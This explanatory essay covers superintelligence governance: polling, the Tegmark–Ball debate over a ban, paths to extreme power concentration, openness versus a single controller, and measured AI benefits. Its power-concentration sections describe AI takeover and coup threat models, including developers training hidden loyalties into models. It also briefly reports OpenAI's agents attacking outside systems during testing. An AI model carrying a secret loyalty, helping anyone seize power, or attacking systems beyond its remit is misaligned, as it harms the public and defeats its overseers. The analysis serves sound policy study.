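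Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the ban. Alignment researchers should have been solving problems for years and should agree on which methods work. There should be strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Their list does not include public support, which is one of the two conditions in the October 2025 statement.

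### The survey behind the claim of public support

The Future of Life Institute released its statement together with a poll, which is detailed in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI. They also read that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. The description was fairly balanced, although the remark about months or weeks may have alarmed some people.

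Thirty per cent said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. These two groups make up the 64% that campaigners cite. Only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the firm classed another 16% as ambiguous. People who knew more about what AI can already do were more cautious. Of those who scored highest on the firm's questions about this, 72% were in the "never" or "only after confirmation" groups, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest.

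Tegmark has made a stronger claim, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". The 95% is therefore everyone else, including people with no opinion and people who would let companies carry on as normal.

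The poll is better evidence that people want caution than that they prefer a ban to strict oversight. While 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% must have supported both. Most respondents also saw good reasons to build superhuman AI, with 67% citing the chance to solve all major scientific challenges.

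In this poll, 65% thought that the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. In a separate YouGov survey in March 2025, 74% worried about technology companies' power.

### Tegmark's debate with Dean Ball

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued against the statement in the November 2025 debate. He began by arguing that superintelligence is difficult to define in a law. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, compressed a century of science into a decade, and wrote better code and legal arguments than any human. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would threaten humanity. A law broad enough to catch a dangerous superintelligence would probably ban this system too.

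Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Regulators could list the harms that society won't accept and make companies prove that their systems would not cause them. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Governments require drug manufacturers to look for every kind of side effect in clinical trials and to convince independent experts that the benefits justify the risks, rather than specifically banning drugs that cause missing limbs.

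Ball correctly called this a licensing regime. Tegmark's version of the prohibition differs from strict oversight mainly in how much proof it requires. It also seems weaker than the statement he was defending, because he spoke mostly of approval before launch, while the statement would prohibit development. That difference has mattered more since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems while the company was still testing them.

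Ball doubted that licensing would work either. Aviation regulators check that a plane's parts meet detailed standards, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash. Nobody has comparable standards for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected that people whose businesses or jobs were threatened by AI would use the licensing body to fight it. He would not worry about the results if the Supreme Court voted only on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But a panel that included trade unions might reject a safe and useful model because it would eliminate jobs.

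Tegmark offered to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government. This would largely answer Ball's objection, but it would disappoint signatories such as Bannon and Sanders, whose concerns are in large part about jobs.

Like DebateUS, Ball thought it might be impossible to prove superintelligence safe without building at least large parts of one. He added that under a ban, only a specially approved group could build these, and it would have a monopoly.

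The draft treaty addresses only part of this. Researchers could build a record of success on existing models, but they could not train much stronger ones to test whether their methods still worked. The final stage would be a single monitored project, which is very close to the approved group that Ball fears. The condition of public support could be just as hard to meet. If the 30% of Americans who say "never" did not change their minds, almost everyone else would have to be in favour for support to be strong.

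Tegmark said the institute had left the statement vague on purpose. He said people agreed that child pornography should be illegal before lawyers had settled exactly what counted as a child or as pornography, and that this agreement gave experts the political backing to work out the details. The comparison is reasonable for deciding what to ban, but it doesn't help in deciding when to lift the ban, because nobody intends to legalise child pornography.

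Much of the disagreement between Ball and Tegmark is about how likely a disaster is. Ball put the chance of AI taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. He suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would not have released their drug either if they had known what it did.

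Ball also argued that technologies had always helped improve themselves, as when people used iron tools to make better iron, and that none had ever run out of control. Tegmark thought this was because humans had always been part of the process and kept it slow. If machines could do all the work, he expected progress to be more like the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb.

Their estimates also explain why each puts the burden of proof on the other side. Ball's estimate of the total risk is hundreds of times smaller than the eight percentage points that would justify a ten-year delay for people now alive. Tegmark's is more than ten times that threshold, although he was estimating the chance of losing control, which some people might survive.

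## The case against letting one company or state control it

Ball's worry about an approved group with a monopoly applies even if nobody loses control of an AI. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) distinguishes intent alignment, in which the system reliably obeys its operator, from value alignment, in which it follows an impersonal set of values regardless of who gives the orders. A superintelligence with perfect intent alignment would plan a coup as competently as it would design a vaccine. Value alignment would remove only part of the problem, because somebody would still have to choose the values.

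Progress on alignment could even increase the danger of a single controller. A would-be dictator has good reason not to give an army to a machine that might disobey, and alignment could remove that reason. Sam Altman has named concentration of power and a failure of alignment as the two things that could derail AI progress (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*).

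Power is unequal today, but many countries and companies still share it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. Anyone who wanted to dominate the world would therefore start far from that goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentration alone is not a catastrophe. A convincing warning also needs an account of how the power would do harm and why the usual means of correction would fail.

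A single controller might emerge in three main ways. A company could get so far ahead in AI research that its rivals never catch up. A state could turn a lead in AI into military supremacy. A small group inside a company or government could use AI to replace the people whose cooperation it now needs.

### A company that outruns its rivals

The top AI companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* how such a small lead could become enormous. Once AI does research as well as a company's own staff, progress speeds up, and a gap of a few months then means a much larger gap in ability.

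*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead gets proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose two companies are three months apart. If AI's abilities double every year, the leader stays about 19% ahead. Now suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader is still about 19% ahead after a year, but it is twice as capable as its rival after 21 months and nearly nine times as capable before the second year is over.

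In practice, doubling times can't keep getting shorter. Experiments need chips, and chip factories take years to build. If the leader hits such a limit, its rival can close the gap. The lead could also disappear if employees change jobs, thieves copy the model or the leader stops to deal with a safety problem.

If the lead lasted, the company could charge monopoly prices. A customer will pay up to the difference in value to it between the best model and the next-best one, so the price could rise as the gap widened. The company might also keep its best model to itself and use it to compete with its former customers. Competition law could stop this, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and didn't win a ruling until August 2024.

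Wealth on this scale could buy political influence even if elections continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describes a future in which voters elect whoever offers the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. In her scenario, most people accept this because they are getting richer.

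So far, AI money has had mixed success in politics. Leading the Future, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on US elections, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and aimed to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the committee had gone a quarter without a new donation, and that committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of funding. This suggests that money can't easily overcome an electorate that wants regulation, but it is weaker evidence about a future company that could outspend all its opponents combined.

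To dominate a country outright, the company would also have to overcome the government, and Cotra suggests two ways it could. Police and armed forces might come to rely on the company's AI because nothing else could protect them against equally advanced attacks. If the company had trained that AI to obey its chief executive, it would secretly serve the executive while working for the government. Alternatively, the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

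Governments have a good chance of preventing a company takeover, because they can see a company becoming too powerful and they start with control of the armed forces. The US government's temporary shutdown of Anthropic's best models shows that it can already act against a frontier developer. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) therefore puts the chance of a takeover led only by the head of an AI company at about 8%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. But the government's advantage could shrink if hospitals, banks and the army all depended on the company's models for their defence, because a shutdown would then be much harder to order.

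### A state that gains military supremacy

On the same assumptions, nonplus estimates a roughly 23% chance of a world ruled by a group of under 25 people, with most of this risk involving a head of government. In the two most likely cases, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. The figures come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so they are more useful for ranking the dangers than for measuring them.

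A state with a decisive strategic advantage could forcibly stop every other AI programme, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes. Some strategists hope that the United States and its allies will gain this advantage first, then press other countries into agreeing not to build such systems and perhaps encourage democratic reform. Any such state would face several difficult steps, whatever its intentions.

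| What the state must do | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Control the best AI, by building it or by taking over a company | Rivals steal the model or build their own soon afterwards |
| Turn new designs into large numbers of working weapons | Factories, materials and testing take time |
| Neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons | A few hidden missiles may be enough to deter an attack |
| Finish before its rivals react | Rivals threaten war, attack data centres or cut off parts for making chips |

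Overcoming nuclear deterrence looks like the hardest step. The United States has far stronger conventional forces than North Korea, but North Korea's small nuclear arsenal makes an attack extremely dangerous. A superintelligence might find ways to locate submarines or shoot down missiles reliably, but its owner would have to be very confident that no missile would get through.

Hacking might be an easier way to seize control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that a cyberattack on an automated military could give the attacker control of its forces, whereas bombing would only destroy them. A country that automated its army to keep up with rivals could therefore lose it without a battle. Nuclear forces that run on old, isolated equipment would be harder to capture this way.

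A leading state might also avoid war by growing much faster than everyone else and claiming resources that nobody yet uses, such as those in space. Other countries would struggle to say when this justified a military response.

An attempt by one company or state to control transformative AI could be disastrous even if it failed. Governments that believed a rival was about to become invincible would have a reason to attack while they still could, and they might do so without confirming that they were right.

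### A small group that no longer needs other people

Every ruler so far has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused an order to storm the Russian parliament. Automated forces might have carried out the order.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests reliably only because they could not function without people's participation. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI did the work and generated most of the tax revenue, leaders would lose much of their practical reason to keep citizens healthy, educated or content. This could happen gradually, without anyone plotting a coup, as organisations that kept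 people in charge lost out to those that didn't.

A deliberate seizure of power could be much quicker. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligence, and draws on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In the extreme case that the three describe, one person has millions of superintelligent systems helping them take over. The plotters would need several things:

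- AI has to replace enough soldiers, police and officials that refusals by the remaining people no longer matter.
- The replacements have to obey the plotters even when their orders are illegal. A head of state might demand this openly. A developer might instead train a hidden loyalty into models that it later sold to the government.
- Nobody else can have AI good enough to discover the plot or resist it.
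- The group has to stay united after it wins, or one member has to remove the others.

Each of these could fail. Armies may keep people in command, or buy systems from several suppliers so that they don't all share one hidden loyalty. Inspectors might find the loyalty during testing. The plotters would also have to trust their AI with the whole operation, and if they had misjudged its alignment, they might end up under its control.

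Exclusive access to advanced AI could help plotters seize power long before armies are fully automated. Davidson and colleagues point out that it would give them expert advice on strategy, propaganda and weaknesses in constitutional law. An elected leader could use this advice to stay in office illegitimately with the help of human officials, who might not realise what they were assisting until it was too late. This seems more plausible in the near future than a coup by robots, because elected leaders already undermine democracies in this way without AI.

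Anthropic and the US Department of War have already clashed over who commands these systems, a dispute that Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Either outcome of such a dispute has drawbacks. If the company wins, private executives can limit what an elected government does, but if the government wins, it removes one of the few outside checks on how it uses AI.

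### Whether the first AGI project would become a world government

A project might become dominant without setting out to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out the argument in four steps:

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide what the system should obey. By default, the project's own governing board has the final say, including when the written rules are unclear or need changing.
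2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows.
3. Superintelligence gives the project such a large advantage that it could dominate the world unless others stopped it quickly.
4. The project therefore decides what happens next. It might share the technology or hand power back, but that would be its own choice.

In a scenario that Forethought acknowledges is speculative, the project automates at least 99% of the economy, quickly raises an army, disarms other countries without bloodshed and prevents anyone else from building superintelligence.

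The argument depends heavily on the second and third steps, and therefore on the kind of acceleration that occurs. It would have to be fast, last long enough to produce vastly superior systems, and take place largely inside the project. Amodei's account of AI progress since the summer of 2026 is some evidence of speed, but much weaker evidence of how long the acceleration can last. The last condition is not met at present, because American developers depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. A superintelligence might design a way round this, but building the factories would still take time.

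How likely a project is to become a world government also depends on who runs it. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become one, because its own government can take it over. A national project would face no such obstacle at home, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it shared the model. A coalition of governments would be the hardest to stop because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it might include the whole chip supply chain.

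Despite this, Forethought tentatively concludes that the prospect of a world government makes a coalition of democracies more desirable, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The coalition is thus the most likely of the three to end up governing the world, but the least likely to do so as a dictatorship. Someone who objects to any world government, even a democratic one, would conclude the opposite.

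Forethought expects the prospect of world government to make countries outside the coalition more willing to steal the model, take shortcuts on safety or bomb the project. It therefore wants the coalition to offer these countries major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, though it is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. Such guarantees would be hard to believe if the coalition could break them without consequences.

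### Openness as a remedy

If the danger is that one group has exclusive access, an obvious response is to give everyone access. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems, made an early case for this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a proposal to license the most capable models.

Howard's argument starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator that demands such a guarantee has to keep the full model away from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But people inside the company can still study the model's parameters, retrain it for new purposes and use it to build better models, so their advantage grows over time. Everyone who wants power then has a reason to steal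 the model, spend enough to train another, or get a job at the company or the licensing board. Howard thought the board might become the most powerful group in the world.

He preferred open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argued that most people would use them to create and protect, and that independent experts could find dangers a company had missed. He thought governments should regulate harmful uses of AI, require people to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and strengthen that infrastructure against attack.

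Howard explains well how safety rules could create the kind of power they are supposed to contain, but later events have weakened parts of his argument. He supported his advice not to rush with a forecast that transformative AGI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That forecast is hard to defend now that AI does a growing share of AI research. He also argued that only using a model can cause harm, not developing it, but the attacks that OpenAI's agents carried out during testing count against this.

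The main objection to openness is that it also gives everyone dangerous abilities. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and nobody can recall the copies. Borretti includes such a model among the systems that might help someone cause a pandemic. A few malicious people might be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most people are not malicious, as Howard points out. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

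Open models would help defenders too, but whether they help defenders or attackers more depends on the threat. A software company can use AI to find a flaw and send every customer a fix within days. With a new virus, an attacker has to succeed only once, while protecting a population requires vaccines, factories and the cooperation of millions of people.

Releasing models publicly may also spread power less than it seems to. Anyone can download a public model, but running millions of copies takes enormous data centres. A state or company with most of the world's chips could use a publicly available superintelligence on a scale nobody else could match.

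Cotra proposes a less drastic rule that would require companies to sell access to any model they use internally. Outsiders would then have the same quality of AI, while the company could still monitor its customers and refuse dangerous requests. This would prevent a secret lead, provided an independent body could verify that the company was not hiding a better model. But the company could still cut off a customer.

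### The defence of a single controller

If openness can put mass destruction within reach of thousands of people, having only one controller seems less unreasonable. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone.

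A singleton's main attraction is that it could solve problems that competing states can't. Each state may build a weapon only because it fears that others will, even though all of them would be safer without it. A singleton could forbid the weapon. Competition creates a similar problem in AI. Cotra acknowledges that keeping several companies level would leave them less time for safety work, whereas a controller with no rivals could delay a model for years without losing its position. It could also apply one safety standard everywhere and stop anyone from copying a dangerous system.

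Bostrom also thinks a singleton created in advance might prevent extreme inequality. If some group is going to gain a decisive advantage anyway, agreeing on a fair world authority first may be better than letting the winner of a race decide how to share the benefits.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a more urgent reason. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and batteries. Censorship would not help for long, because other people could rediscover the method. States would need to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept nearly every attempt, and an international authority would have to make sure every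 state did so.

To show how far this might go, he describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He argues that governments may need to develop some of this capacity before a threat appears, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. By this argument, one sufficiently dominant superpower could provide this surveillance and enforcement without any global institution.

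Bostrom warns that this system could protect despots from rebellion, and he explicitly offers no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. The case for a single controller is much weaker if such inventions are rare, or if defences usually improve along with weapons.

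### What would keep a single controller benign

Bostrom's essay on singletons explains why a bad world government would be much worse than a bad national one. A badly run country may fall behind its competitors or face foreign intervention, and its people can emigrate, borrow ideas from abroad or see that others live better. None of these corrections would work under a singleton, and advanced surveillance might let a bad one last forever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve a variety of societies, but a bad one would have no reason to.

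If superintelligence produced enough wealth, giving everyone a comfortable life would take only a tiny share of it, so even a slightly altruistic ruler might do it. This is some reassurance against mass poverty, though many rich rulers have been cruel. People would also have no remedy if the ruler later stopped providing for them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the kindness could end at any moment.

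Dividing control among more people should reduce this risk, and Forethought tries to estimate how much it matters. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought infers that avoiding autocracy matters far more than including every country. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

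The arithmetic works only if a large sample of people roughly represents the rest. Citizens of rich democracies may share interests that conflict with those of everyone else, such as over how to divide the new wealth. People's opinions about their own country also don't show how its government would vote in an international project. Two Forethought papers lean in different directions on centralisation. *An international project to develop AGI* sees most of the benefit in a project that both has a monopoly and prevents its leading member from becoming a dictatorship, while *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively judges centralisation harmful because it would concentrate power.

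Another safeguard would be to make the arrangement temporary. Forethought's example is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments founded under interim rules in 1964 and gave a permanent structure in 1973. But Intelsat could not have used its satellites to overpower its member governments. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the end date of its authority, and nobody could force it to give up control.

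The limits could instead be built into the AI. Cotra wants companies to train their models to obey the law above the company, with internal controls that make it hard to add a secret loyalty. Such a model might refuse to help its developer seize power. But whoever controls the training could try to replace it with a more obedient model, and anyone in control of the legislature could change the law. Outside inspectors would therefore need access to the training process before the project gained its advantage. Afterwards, they could enforce the rules only if the project still needed something from the rest of the world, such as chips.

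## What benefits AI has delivered and which of them need general systems

People who are willing to accept some risk of a single controller, or of losing control altogether, are usually willing because they expect enormous benefits from AI. Most of those benefits are still forecasts. By December 2026 researchers had measured gains in several fields, but the gains were spectacular only in mathematics.

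The kind of system that produces each benefit of AI matters as much as the size of the benefit. Prohibiting superintelligence would sacrifice little if specialised programs can produce most of what people want from AI, but a great deal if only the most general and capable systems can.

### What researchers have measured

In medicine, the clearest test case is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used one AI program, PandaOmics, to choose a protein to block and another, Chemistry42, to design a molecule that blocks it, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. Finding the molecule took 18 months. It took 30 months to get from the start of the search for a protein to target to the end of the first safety tests in people, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy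 for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

In the next trial, doctors gave rentosertib to 54 patients at three different dosages and a placebo to 17. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than before, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The result is encouraging, but with groups this small, some of the difference could be luck. The Phase 3 trial, which is meant to test whether the drug works, will follow about 320 patients for a year. Insilico announced that the first of them had received a dose on 9 September 2026. Rentosertib has not yet helped anyone outside a trial, and the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well.

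Mathematics has moved much faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in about six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

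OpenAI published 372 results on a single day in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of them. Each result took an average of about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

These proofs have had little practical use yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One result is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly to process sound and images. The improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. He has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once mathematicians understand them.

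In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that GDP would be about 0.3% smaller without the boom in data centres, or 0.6% smaller without both the boom and the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because he assumes that three quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports, which don't add to American output.

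This modest figure measures the effect of spending on data centres rather than a benefit of AI itself, and a boom in building anything else might have done much the same. Furman leaves out whatever AI does for productivity once the data centres are running, and calls the signs of it so far "debatable and not large". In his model, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. That is much milder than the recession Bostrom fears from a pause, although Furman warns that this is only one model.

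Other economists also find little effect on productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), written by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. American output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites growth of just 0.07% in a measure that excludes the effects of extra equipment and of using workers and machines more intensively. These figures mostly predate the acceleration in AI since the summer of 2026, so they don't show what the newest models can do for the economy. Carollo and colleagues still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

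### Three trials of AI tutors, and a fourth

The evidence on AI's effects is better for education than for the economy as a whole, because researchers can assign some classes to use AI and others not to. However, these experiments have produced conflicting results.

In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI ran a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Google's Gemini model in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, with students working in pairs. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) puts the average gain at 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm, which wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini. Students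 who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Students who had fallen behind practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. They gained only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the platform's exercises achieve without AI. The typical student wrote to Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

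An AI tutor seems to have lowered students' grades at a large American public university. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 students and compared sections of the same course. They found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence was weaker. Students with the tutor were also much less active on the course website, so the tutor may have displaced work that would have taught them more.

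Another trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), had a much better outcome. Instructors designed their own uses of AI for their classes, and scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations on exams that students mostly took in person with pen and paper.

The two large gains came where teachers planned the use of AI themselves, whereas students in Tennessee were given an AI tutor they could ignore. This difference is only a plausible explanation for the results, because the comparison covers very different countries and age groups. If it is correct, better models alone won't do much for schools. The potential benefit is large. Oreopoulos and Low note that human tutoring raises achievement by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programmes often cost thousands of dollars per student each year, while the Tennessee programme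 cost about $15.

### Why a fast discovery can help people slowly

So far, AI has mainly sped up the early part of drug development. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company needs 9 to 18 months to find a drug candidate, after which "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The last stage of developing Insilico's drug rentosertib should alone take at least twice as long as finding the molecule did. Even if an AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, patients would get the drug only about 18 months earlier.

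Much of the remaining time is hard to remove. To test whether a drug slows lung scarring over a year, doctors have to watch patients for a year. They also have to find suitable volunteers. A drug that looks good in the laboratory may prove useless or harmful in people, and roughly nine in ten of the drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

Trials can go faster in an emergency. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Governments had paid companies to build up production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was spreading so quickly that a trial with 30,000 volunteers could show a difference between vaccine and placebo within months. Alzheimer's and lung fibrosis develop slowly, so money and urgency would shorten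 trials of treatments for them much less.

A treatment that works can still be hard to manufacture. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. In 1941, doctors in Oxford gave it to a policeman with a severe infection, and he began to recover. But they ran out of the drug, despite extracting it from his urine for reuse, and he died. Companies learned to mass-produce it only later in the Second World War. Modern factories are far better, but a new kind of treatment, such as one that uses a patient's own cells, may still need equipment and trained staff that few hospitals have.

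People also have to use AI to benefit from it. The students in Tennessee had free access to an AI tutor during compulsory lessons and mostly didn't use it. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI only lightly or not at all.

In September 2026, Amodei repeated his forecast that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. A company that started looking for a new drug that month and moved at rentosertib's pace would need 30 months to get through the initial safety tests. Going from the start of Phase 3 to approval would take at least another three years. Even if the trials in between took no time, the drug would not reach patients before the spring of 2032. The five-year version of the forecast therefore depends on drugs already in human trials, or on much faster trials. Rentosertib also isn't expected to be a cure, though Zhavoronkov hopes it will beat existing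 treatments and change the course of the disease.

The ten-year version is easier to defend. Trials delay new drugs, but a thousand drugs can go through trials at the same time if there are enough patients, doctors and money. AI might also choose candidates so well that far fewer fail. By 2036 researchers could perhaps know how to treat most major diseases, though the treatments for many of them would not yet be available to patients.

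Because of the same delay, if governments stopped the development of stronger models tomorrow, the new medicines of the next few years would still arrive, since companies have already found nearly all of them. The loss would come later, from drugs that nobody had started to look for when the pause began. Its size would depend on how well researchers could do with the systems they were still allowed to build.

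### Aguirre's proposal to build tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks they could do very well. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes building "tool AI" and giving up systems that combine generality (the ability to handle many kinds of task), autonomy (the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing it) and high capability.

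The proposal would still allow a system with only one or two of these properties. AlphaFold is extremely capable, but only at one kind of task. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject is general and may be very capable, but it acts only when asked. Tool AI is therefore a broader category than specialised AI, so the proposal would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits than it may seem to. For example, a doctor could still consult a general model about a difficult case.

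Eric Drexler had made a similar argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought that a large collection of AI services, each built for a limited task, could do the work people want from a superintelligence without any single agent that had long-term goals of its own.

In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, agrees with Aguirre that there may be many ways to design AI without the usual danger that it will seek power, such as making it narrower, less autonomous or concerned only with short-term goals. Such systems might provide many of the same benefits. They could also strengthen the case for slowing down, because fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence if these tools made them healthier in the meantime. But Carlsmith guesses that "the trade-offs here will bite harder" than Aguirre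 hopes, and he warns supporters of restraint against playing them down.

A good reason to share this doubt is that autonomy saves people's time. OpenAI's model could work on thousands of mathematical problems because no mathematician had to approve each step. With a person in charge throughout, the work can go only as fast as that person can read. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that this gives autonomous systems an economic advantage, so competition will push people to turn their tools into agents. Making this change is also easy, since a programmer can connect a chatbot to a web browser and tell it to keep going until the job is finished.

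Adopting Aguirre's proposal would mean giving up more now than when he made it. In early 2025 agents were unreliable, so giving them up would mostly have meant forgoing a future product. By late 2026 they were writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. A strict version of his rule would now take away tools many people use every day.

### Which systems produced the measured benefits

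The benefits measured so far came from both specialised and general systems.

| Benefit | System that produced it | Kind of system | Would it count as a tool for Aguirre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | PandaOmics and Chemistry42 | Specialised | Yes |
| Better mathematics scores in Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro | General | Yes, since it only talks with students |
| Small gains in Tennessee | Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo, which launched on GPT-4 | A specialised platform with a general model added | Yes |
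| Solutions to open mathematical problems | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic | General | Doubtful, since they can work alone for hours |
| Higher US GDP | Data centres, built largely for generative AI | Mostly general | Not applicable, since the gain comes from construction and share prices |

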